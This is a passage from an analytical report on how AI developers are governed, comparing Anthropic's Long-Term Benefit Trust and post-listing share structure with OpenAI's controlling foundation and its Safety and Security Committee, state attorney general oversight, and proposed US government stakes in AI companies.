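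The trust's power over the board allows a founder to sit on the nominating committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic counts as one because the trust can choose most of the board. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee, which gave her a say in whether the trust gets its fourth director.

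Suppose the trust's three directors want to delay a release and the three elected by shareholders want to go ahead. The seventh director decides. If that director votes to release, the trust's directors lose four to three, and the trustees cannot change the result by replacing them. If the seventh seat is empty, the board splits evenly, a motion to delay fails and the managers' plan stands.

The founders cannot install an ally in the seventh seat on their own, because the trust nominates the director. The seat will probably go to someone both sides accept, who could be a good independent director or merely an inoffensive one. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with their directors would have to go to the trouble of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

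### Who can overrule the trustees

Critics argued in 2023 and 2024 that stockholders might be able to strip the trust of its powers, including this one, whenever it became inconvenient. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large the majority had to be. Amazon and Google had supplied most of the $7 billion that Anthropic raised in the year to May 2024, so critics feared that a few big investors might be enough to form that majority.

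Anthropic had explained why it included these "failsafe" provisions when it announced the trust. It said the design was an experiment, and that experiments seldom go right the first time. The company wanted to be able to fix mistakes without making the trust easy to dismantle. It would therefore raise the required majority as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and more would be at stake.

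The old charter seems to have followed that plan. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), an automated comparison of claims with the charter's text, found that from November 2025, changing the trust required either 85% of the voting power or an alternative route that needed at least 75% of the founders' voting common stock. Its companion entry, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), gives the earlier threshold as 75% of voting power, also with an alternative route through the founders' and investors' shares. Automated checks can misread a legal text, so these figures are provisional.

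If this is right, critics were correct that stockholders could disable the trust, but by late 2025 the big investors could hardly have done so without the founders. Just before the listing, the seven founders together held about 25% of the Class A stock. If their share of the votes under the old charter was close to that, they could have blocked an 85% majority by themselves.

In June, Fortune (2026) described an academic paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but argued that it had not solved the tension between mission and profit. The paper treated the investors' power to end the arrangement by a supermajority as the key difference between the two companies. An exit written into the charter at least lets everyone know in advance whose agreement it requires. Investors without such an exit may pressure the overseers instead, as Microsoft and others did at OpenAI in 2023.

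The listing changed who must agree to overrule the trust. According to Mowshowitz's reading in thezvi, the founders and employees can now do so together. The employees' role appears to come from their Class E shares. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity, with larger pledges bringing more votes.

This largely answers the old fear about Amazon and Google, whose Class N shares have no general votes. Public investors cannot outvote the founders either. But it creates a more awkward problem in a dispute over whether to release a model. The trustees would most likely be trying to restrain the founders, several of whom run the company, and the founders could ask their own employees to help remove the restraint.

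It is hard to say how much protection the employees would provide. At OpenAI in 2023, staff who held valuable shares joined the campaign to bring back the chief executive the board had fired. Anthropic's Class E voters might behave differently, because the most influential of them have given up their personal claim to the pledged shares, and they may have joined the company for its mission. But they also work for the founders, and many presumably trust the founders more than the five trustees, whom they seldom meet. The trust's best protection may be that overriding it at a listed company would be a public admission that the structure had failed.

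### When the founders leave

Class F can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. A further period of 450 days then begins, after which the company takes back the share without paying for it, according to Libnanews. The process takes at least 540 days, or about a year and a half. To be eligible, a founder must keep a minimum number of shares, according to a September report by The Information carried in CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*. Class F can also end for other reasons, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC.

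The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time. The trust keeps its right to appoint directors as long as its Class T share exists, and the Class A holders take over the votes that the founders used to dominate. These ordinary investors will then be the only stockholders with general votes, so if the charter still allows anyone to overrule the trust, it will be them.

To slow a takeover, the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders cannot replace all of their directors in a single year. If the Class T share ever passes to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, the directors must still follow the company's public benefit provisions.

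Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone, but well after Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If so, the trust will be most powerful only after the most dangerous decisions have been made, and until then the founders' judgement will matter more.

### Lawsuits and information

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so nobody can sue the trustees as one. For example, someone whose hospital lost its computers to an AI-assisted attack could not ask a court to make the trustees do their job. Under the trust agreement, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough.

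That is a strange list of enforcers for a trust that exists to restrain the company and its stockholders. Managers have little reason to sue trustees for being too relaxed about safety, and most investors would sooner sue them for being too cautious. A fund that cares about safety might buy a large stake so that it could sue if necessary, but at Anthropic's size that would be expensive.

The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue the directors over their balancing duty. It lowered the required holding from 2% of the company to $2 million of shares, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. A worried philanthropist could afford that, but the suit would still be hard to win.

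Trustees can also act only on problems they know about. Their Class T share entitles them to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company's business or organisation. A right like this would cover a merger, but it is less clear whether it would cover a model release, because the chief executive can usually approve one without board action.

The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, CNA reported, which gives them chances to ask for test results. But advisers normally see only what managers choose to show them. Gadinis expects the listing to produce much more information, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their confidence. The trustees would get those answers when everyone else does, which may be after the model is on sale.

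### The test case under the trust

Suppose Anthropic is the developer in the test case. The dispute between managers and safety staff would most naturally reach the board through the safety and risk committee. If Narasimhan or Liddell hears of it, either can ask the full board to take it up. The trustees might hear from a director, or from managers who want their advice, but their right to be notified doesn't clearly oblige anyone to tell them about the dispute.

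The chief executive makes the decision unless four of the seven directors overrule him. He is a director himself, and his sister is likely to be another. The trustees can urge their three directors to vote for a delay but cannot order them to, because directors have to use their own judgement on the company's behalf. The trustees can remove a director who refuses, but they would then need a replacement willing to join the board of a trillion-dollar company within weeks and vote against its chief executive almost at once. Even if they found one, they would still need the seventh director's vote to reach four.

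So the trust can do little about a release that is already close, and its influence depends mostly on which directors it chose long before. If the trustees have spent years choosing directors who ask hard questions about testing, the board may order the delay without hearing from the trustees. Two months is probably too short to fix a board chosen mainly for business experience.

A board that voted for the delay would be hard to remove or sue. Investors who objected could not outvote the founders, and even the founders can replace only three directors by an ordinary vote. Removing the rest would require the trustees' agreement or the employees' help in overruling the trustees. Delaware's recent ruling on public benefit corporations would also make it hard to sue the directors for giving up revenue. The trust protects a cautious board well, but it does much less to restrain founders who have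 decided to take a risk.

If the model is released on schedule, the trustees can later replace the directors who allowed it. To decide whether to do so, they would need to know whether the cyber tests were sound, and the people best placed to tell them are the managers who relied on those tests. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic has agreed to admit could give a second opinion, if the evaluators are allowed to report to the trustees as well as to the company.

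## A charity that controls the company: OpenAI's foundation

Only Anthropic and some of its stockholders can sue its trustees. By contrast, a state attorney general, the chief law officer of a US state, can sue a charity's directors on the public's behalf. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, comes under this kind of supervision because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, chooses the company's directors and owns about a quarter of its shares.

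### The case for charitable control

A charity's directors have a legal duty to pursue its purpose. OpenAI's charity exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Its directors would breach their duty if they approved a dangerous release to earn more money, although an ordinary company's directors might have a duty to approve the same release.

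OpenAI's charity is meant to benefit humanity, which cannot go to court as a client, so charity law has a public official enforce the charity's duties. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI explains that the state's attorney general is primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts, including those of out-of-state charities with assets in California. OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation based in California, so it answers to the attorneys general of both states. They can sue without owning shares and receive no dividends that a product delay would reduce.

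But states have interests of their own. The memorandum credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion of economic impact a year in California, and commits it to keeping its headquarters there.

Defenders also argue that a charity can restrain a company and still let it compete. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware praised an arrangement that kept a non-profit in control while giving the company the flexibility to compete, according to his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025). The charity's shares also bring part of OpenAI's profits to the public. The charity has promised $25 billion in grants, mainly for health and for protection against the risks of AI, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI reaches new agreement with Microsoft to change its corporate structure* (2025).

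### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Investors could earn a capped return from the subsidiary, but the charity's board governed it and the investors had no vote. In November 2023, the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outside directors.

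On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Four of the board's six votes were enough for both decisions, and the board did not need the consent of Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and heard the news only shortly before the public.

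Microsoft had no power to reverse the board's decision, but it could hire the people who disagreed with it. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to much of its technology, so employees could have continued much of their work there. Employees also stood to lose money, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

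The board weakened its position by giving almost no reasons for dismissing Altman. Sutskever changed sides and signed the employees' letter. Late on 21 November, the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair.

The directors could legally have refused, but they would then have controlled a company with hardly any staff. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety. The episode therefore shows how hard it is to remove a popular chief executive without explanation, but it is weaker evidence that a board would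 struggle to delay one model if it could show its staff the test results.

### The 2025 reorganisation

OpenAI wanted to raise much more money than its capped returns would attract. Its December 2024 plan would have created a typical public benefit corporation and a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose. Other charities and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) called their arguments "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then, the company had announced, after talks with both attorneys general, that the charity would stay in control.

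That change of plan is good evidence that an attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, spent more than a year on her review before announcing that she would not object to the revised plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta signed his memorandum the day before her announcement.

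The reorganisation ended the cap on investors' returns and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the foundation received about 26% of the new corporation, worth $130 billion at the time. Microsoft received about 27%, which left 47% for employees and other investors.

The foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, called Class N, not through its 26% stake. These shares give the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. (Anthropic uses the same letter for shares with almost no votes.) The company also needs the foundation's written approval for several changes, including a sale of the company and the creation of any other shares that could elect directors.

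| Matter | What the foundation can do | What California's attorney general is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Company's directors | Appoint and remove all of them | 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to end its sole right to appoint |
| Company's mission | Refuse a change | 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change |
| Change of control | Refuse a sale | 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees |
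| Safety committee's authority | Set it | Advance notice of any material change |
| Model release | Stop it, through the safety committee | No specific notice |

The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the changes that require 21 days' notice. Senior company managers must also be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. These rights mostly protect OpenAI's structure, so OpenAI could start selling a dangerous model between two quarterly meetings without breaking any notice requirement.

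### Mission before profit

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance stockholders' returns against other interests. Under the California Department of Justice's memorandum, however, the company's charter requires OpenAI's directors to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security matters. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders, including the foundation, one of the largest.

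Under this rule, the directors in the second section's worked example would leave out the owners' $20 billion. They would compare $30 billion of benefit to users with an expected loss of $200 billion, and would delay the release. They would approve it only if the risk of an accident was below 0.15%, whereas a board that served only the owners would accept any risk below 2%.

A director who wants to release can still argue that a profitable release might serve the mission indirectly, because revenue pays for safety research. The mission also gives little guidance on how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). The company has not published which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions, so outsiders do not know how often the rule applies.

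### The Safety and Security Committee

The foundation exercises its power over releases through its Safety and Security Committee, a group of its own directors. The chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the information the board regularly gets, along with anything else it is told about AI safety and security.

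The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. This matters when tests are inconclusive, because managers cannot end the discussion by pointing out that the model crossed no threshold. The memorandum also calls for a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

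A power like this is much easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. A delay of a few weeks does not threaten employees' jobs or wipe out the value of their shares, so they have little reason to revolt.

Most of what outsiders know about the committee's use of this power comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against Altman and the company. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model. He said its requests for more information before final review had also caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes his testimony, calls this encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the delays lasted days or months, or whether management minded them.

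### Who made the decisions of 2026

Kolter testified before OpenAI made its most serious decisions of the year, which were to pause training in August and September and to withhold the model GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has described these as its own decisions. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, announced that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, which does not mention the committee. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, an essay OpenAI published on 30 November, credited to Altman, Brockman and the company, also presents the September pause as OpenAI's own choice. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI writes only that its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and that the committee may oversee them.

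The committee may have pressed for the pauses, agreed to them or heard about them afterwards. OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee its investigation into the July attack on Hugging Face, but Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs before the attack.

*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on new models such as Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out two days after classing it as "Critical" in cyber capability. OpenAI then released its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November, according to *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* (Gupta). If the committee does have the final say, it must have approved these releases or chosen not to object. Neither the committee nor OpenAI appears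 to have published its reasons.

This silence makes it hard to hold the committee to account or to credit it with restraint. If Astra causes serious harm, the public will not know whether the committee missed the danger, accepted it or never saw the relevant tests. A pause that management wants is weak evidence of the charity's control, because an investor-owned company could have made the same choice. Stronger evidence would be the committee refusing when managers want to go ahead, and Kolter's two delays are the only recorded cases that might qualify.

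Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) set a higher standard, writing that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His rough personal estimate of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI was 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He doubted that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

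### Directors on both boards

Christiano's appointment also partly answered the critics' main objection, that the foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Christiano and Kolter are the exceptions, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the reorganisation. The memorandum required a second foundation director who isn't on the company's board within a year, and OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

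When directors sit on both boards, the charity largely supervises itself. The foundation can dismiss the company's whole board, but nine of the foundation's directors would be voting on their own dismissal. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's later testimony weakens that claim, though there were only two delays.

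Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo had personal stakes in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board itself decides who qualifies.

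In 2025, OpenAI did not respond when the news outlet CalMatters asked how it would protect the foundation's independence, according to the article Route Fifty carried. When the OpenAI Foundation later announced Christiano's appointment, it said that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions make its governance stronger, and that the attorneys general had helped to strengthen the framework. Directors who serve on both boards must also take yearly training on their duties to each. A practical argument for the overlap is that directors on the company's board learn about problems sooner than outsiders would. But they hear about them mostly from the same managers, and training does little to change that.

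Christiano has technical knowledge that the committee needs, and he can observe the company's board but not vote. He also advises the federal centre that tests AI models, where he will not take part in any OpenAI matters or model evaluations.

The committee may still lack the staff it needs. The company must give the foundation the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement over how much is enough. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the charity had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the charity a "grantmaking organization". A few part-time directors without their own staff can ask for more tests, but they would struggle to judge whether the testing was thorough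 enough.

### A charity that is rich in OpenAI shares

Critics also worry that the foundation's wealth is tied to OpenAI. By September 2026 its stake was worth nearly $200 billion, so a 10% fall in the company's value would cost it about $20 billion. In March it had announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5% of the stake, so nearly all of its wealth will remain tied to the company for some time.

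In the worked example, a shareholder voting only for returns favoured release whatever the size of its stake, and a foundation that considered only its endowment would do the same. The foundation's directors might believe this was the charitable choice, because more money would pay for more medical research.

The mission-only rule is the best reply to this objection, since it forbids the company's directors and the committee to consider the endowment when they decide about safety. An honest director can follow the rule, but it would be hard to prove in court that a director had broken it, because someone who was thinking about the share price could always give other reasons.

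### What the attorneys general can do

Not For Private Gain reported that Jennings had said of her office, "we are not shy to go into the courtroom", and that Bonta had promised to watch OpenAI closely. After the attack on Hugging Face, Bonta opened a formal investigation. At the end of September 2026 he served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He evidently wanted more information than the quarterly meetings had given him.

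On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about it, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He asked the court to order changes in the company's practices and to make it give up any profits from those he considers risky, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer had identified the same problem and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out. It said it had published detailed reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

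Bonta sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He could bring such claims against a company with no charity behind it. He also blamed the attack on a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, which sounds like an accusation that OpenAI has neglected its charitable mission. But nuisance and unfair competition laws may be easier to use than charity law, since he has to prove dangerous or deceptive conduct, not what the directors were thinking. The lawsuit confirms that an attorney general will act against OpenAI, but it does not yet show that charitable control added much to his power.

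It also came four months after the attack. An attorney general can punish a bad decision and perhaps deter the next one, but has little chance of stopping a release two months away unless someone inside the company raises the alarm.

### A share listing

OpenAI confidentially filed papers for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. The coalition Not For Private Gain found that the company had not amended its charter by September, and no listing-related change to the foundation's powers had become public by early December. The coalition asked OpenAI to confirm that Class N and the committee's approval right would remain in place.

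Under the existing terms, OpenAI could sell ordinary shares to the public without giving buyers any say over directors, because the foundation would have to approve any new shares that carried such votes. But the foundation's board can choose to give up its Class N shares, and many of the foundation's rights last only as long as it holds them. The attorney general would almost certainly receive 21 days' notice, since giving up the shares would end the foundation's sole right to appoint directors. The notice would not give him a veto, so if he objected he would have to negotiate or go to court.

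### The test case under the foundation

Suppose OpenAI is the developer in the test case. Kolter will learn of the dispute between managers and safety staff if someone tells the company's board, because he must receive the same safety information as the board. The memorandum does not require managers to tell the board that safety staff disagree with them. In practice, the committee reviews models before major releases and has asked for more data before, so it has a good chance of finding out that the tests were inconclusive. That chance would be better if safety staff could go to the committee directly.

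The chief executive makes the first decision on a release, and the committee can stop it without a majority on the company's board and without replacing anyone. The committee can act on doubt alone, even if the model has crossed no risk threshold. This puts it in a much stronger position than Anthropic's trustees when managers are set on a release.

Investors cannot overrule the committee. The foundation's full board set the committee's authority and could presumably narrow it. Nine of the directors voting on such a change would also sit on the company's board. The board would have to give the attorney general advance notice of a material change, which would make narrowing the committee's authority awkward during a dispute. A less visible risk is that the committee's members, most of whom may also be company directors, will accept management's view and never use their power.

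If the release goes ahead, the attorneys general can ask about it at their next meetings with OpenAI, and Bonta can issue another subpoena. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, but The Fletcher School points out that a public benefit corporation's board decides which harms to disclose. None of this guarantees that an independent expert will examine the cyber tests. The committee could order such an examination and publish the result, which would show whether the charity had controlled the decision.

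## Small state stakes and golden shares

The attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's charity own no part of the company, but a government can also become a shareholder. A small stake brings it income but little say in decisions, while a golden share gives it a veto and pays little or nothing.

Public debate often groups small state stakes with golden shares. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 41 companies in which the second Trump administration has taken or announced a stake. They include both the chipmaker Intel, in which the government has a small stake, and US Steel, in which it has a golden share, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

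### The talks about OpenAI

*OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) cites CNBC reporting that Sam Altman first suggested a government stake in OpenAI to the Trump administration in early 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI publicly proposed a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and could pay the returns to citizens. In early June, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading developers and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026).

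The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI was discussing giving the Trump administration a 5% stake. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's March funding round (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). Other leading American developers would give similar stakes, and all of them would be held in a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The newspaper's two unnamed sources described "early conversations", and people familiar with the talks said a deal might need an act of Congress.

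A 5% stake in OpenAI is worth about $125 per American, so a fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would pay each person about $6 annually. Adding a 5% stake in Anthropic, at its market value at the end of November, would raise the payment to about $16. Stakes of this size would noticeably spread the wealth from AI only if the companies became many times more valuable. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% stake with seats on the board.

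Anthropic seems to have stayed out of the talks. Reuters' *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake* relies on one unnamed person familiar with the matter, and Anthropic declined to comment. Hindustan Times reported that the company has instead floated a "digital dividend" funded by a tax on AI companies. Such a tax could bring the public the same money without making the government a shareholder.

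In an interview with TIME on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading developers but remained noncommittal about taking shares in them, saying, "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. No deal with OpenAI had become public by early December, when people in Washington were discussing a stake in the chip designer Nvidia.

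Congress may be the main obstacle. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* reports that the White House wanted a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests for the public, but bought stakes deal by deal after realising that the fund would need legislation. It counts 41 deals, 22 of which had gone no further than an announcement. The administration might be able to acquire OpenAI shares in the same way, but a fund that pays every citizen would be much harder to set up without legislation. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and a Cato analyst told CBS News that they would look into the existing stakes.

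### The terms of the Intel stake

In August 2025, for example, the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company, according to Intel. It paid largely by converting grants that Intel was due under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories. Intel (2025) told the stock market regulator that the government also received a warrant, which gives it the right to buy up to 240.5 million more shares later at an initial price of $20. Using all of it would raise the government's stake to nearly 15%.

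The deal has gone well as an investment so far. The stake was worth $36 billion in April 2026, a paper gain of $27 billion, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. Trump told TIME that the gain was about $60 billion.

The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. When shareholders vote, it must side with the board, with limited exceptions. This requirement stops officials from using the shares to run the company, but it also strengthens the people who already run it. If every share votes, the board starts with the government's 9.9% and needs about 44.5% of the rest to win.

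An AI developer might like a state shareholder on those terms. If investors tried to replace the directors after a reckless release, the government would have to vote to keep the directors unless one of the exceptions applied.

At OpenAI, a 5% stake would give the government no say in choosing directors, because the foundation appoints them all. At Anthropic, 5% of the Class A shares would carry about 2.5% of the general votes. A 5% stake might still let the government sue the directors over their balancing duty, because it would exceed Delaware's 2% threshold. The threshold is based on shares rather than votes, so even a non-voting fund might be able to sue unless it had waived the right.

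The events before the Intel deal suggest that most of a government's influence can lie outside the formal terms. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to board materials in an unsealed lawsuit described in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026). The materials also include advice that refusal "will have consequences" and that the board should consider what a friendly administration could do for Intel, including with customers. The full meeting notes remain sealed at Intel's request.

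The government pressured Intel through its power over the company's grants, and this worked before it owned any shares. An administration that wants to delay an AI model also already has faster tools than shareholding. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, and Anthropic switched off access to its most advanced models to comply with an export control directive. The government held no stake in either company.

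### Would a state that profits regulate gently?

The main objection to state stakes is that a government will go easy on a company whose profits it shares. Kalash says the government might hesitate, for example, to investigate the company aggressively, hold it liable for harm or break it up. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee but now has "a personal stake in the teams".

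Some people think developers offer shares for this reason. Kalash says a small state stake could serve as "political insurance". Prospect magazine, introducing Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation. Hindustan Times reported that a Forrester Research analyst had told Reuters that a government stake could reassure investors worried about future American regulation. A stake could reassure them only if they expected the government to treat a company it partly owned more gently, or at least more predictably.

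The financial return on a small stake is, by itself, a poor reason to expect the state to be lenient. In the second section's worked example, early release earned the company $20 billion and exposed the public to an expected loss of $200 billion. A 5% stake would bring the state at most $1 billion of that gain, so an official who weighed it against the expected loss would still tell the company to wait. The federal government also takes 21% of a company's taxable profits in corporate tax, which could come to $4.2 billion on the same $20 billion. If the prospect of revenue makes regulators lenient, a 5% stake adds only modestly to the incentive that corporate tax already creates.

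But officials may not weigh the two sums in that way. Anyone can look up the value of a listed stake, and a president can boast about it, as Trump does about Intel, but there is no such public figure for the expected cost of an accident that has not happened. An official who delays a model causes a visible fall in the government's portfolio and gets little credit for any disaster the delay prevents. This version of the objection is stronger because it depends on what politicians notice and claim credit for, and even a small stake can give them something to lose.

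Kalash would put the state's stake in a separate fund with few or no votes, outside the control of any ministry that regulates or buys AI. Any board seats would go to independent people with a narrow financial task. The company would get no exemption from competition, liability or safety law, and no promise of rescue if it failed.

Such a fund would solve part of the problem. Officials could not use its votes to push a release through, and safety regulators would not have to answer for its returns. If every leading developer gave up the same 5%, the government would also have less reason to favour one over another, though it might still favour all of them over newcomers in which it had no stake.

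The fund could not change what elected politicians want. They would still appoint the regulators and take credit for the dividend, and voters who received a yearly payment might object to a rule that reduced it. Few would object over $6 a year, but the pressure would grow with the payment. The fund also could not remove a politician's private interests. Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to CBS News, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

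The more strictly a fund is separated from government testing, the less it can contribute to oversight, a drawback that supporters of separation seldom mention. Trump told CNBC in November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried that it might expose the government to accusations of insider trading. An AI fund would face the same problem if government testers learned that a model was dangerous before the market did. Its managers would have to either stop trading or know nothing about the tests.

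So a non-voting fund removes the conflict at the level of the shares but not at the level of the government. That may be good enough for a 5% stake, as long as regulators are independent for other reasons. The available evidence is thin: the Intel papers concern chips, and they show a government offering favours in return for shares, not relaxing a safety rule. (A later section looks at whether regulators have been more lenient towards public operators in other industries.)

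### Bostrom's case for wide shareholding

A government can also leave ownership of AI developers to others and regulate them instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) defends a version of this in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. People and governments around the world would own the developers of artificial general intelligence, and the government of the country where a developer is based would control safety through law.

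In his fullest example, a single listed company develops AGI in the United States, though he leaves open whether one developer would be better than several. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, may buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The company might have three classes of shares, with one, ten and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class, while the company might reserve the others for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI.

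The American government could still block an unsafe product, or shut down work on more advanced models until the company met its standards. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. The company could also spread its data centres across several countries to make it harder to seize.

Bostrom gives three main reasons for the plan. First, property law is old and well tested, so it may survive a crisis better than an institution invented for AI. Second, wide ownership would give powerful people at home a reason to defend the arrangement. It would also offer rival states a share of the profits and some influence, which might make them less desperate to race or sabotage. Third, the plan could start soon because it is close to how AI companies already work. Anthropic's stock market listing has since brought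 it a step closer.

He also argues that his model is fairer than American nationalisation, which would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. He puts global stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and nationalisation at about 0.96, even if every American had an equal share in the project.

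This works better for money than for control. The founders of Anthropic hold 50.1% of its general votes through their special share. If other investors held the remaining votes as unequally as Bostrom thinks people hold stocks, the Gini coefficient for those votes would be about 0.95 or 0.96, no better than under nationalisation. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread, but he also suggests giving founders the shares with 1,000 votes.

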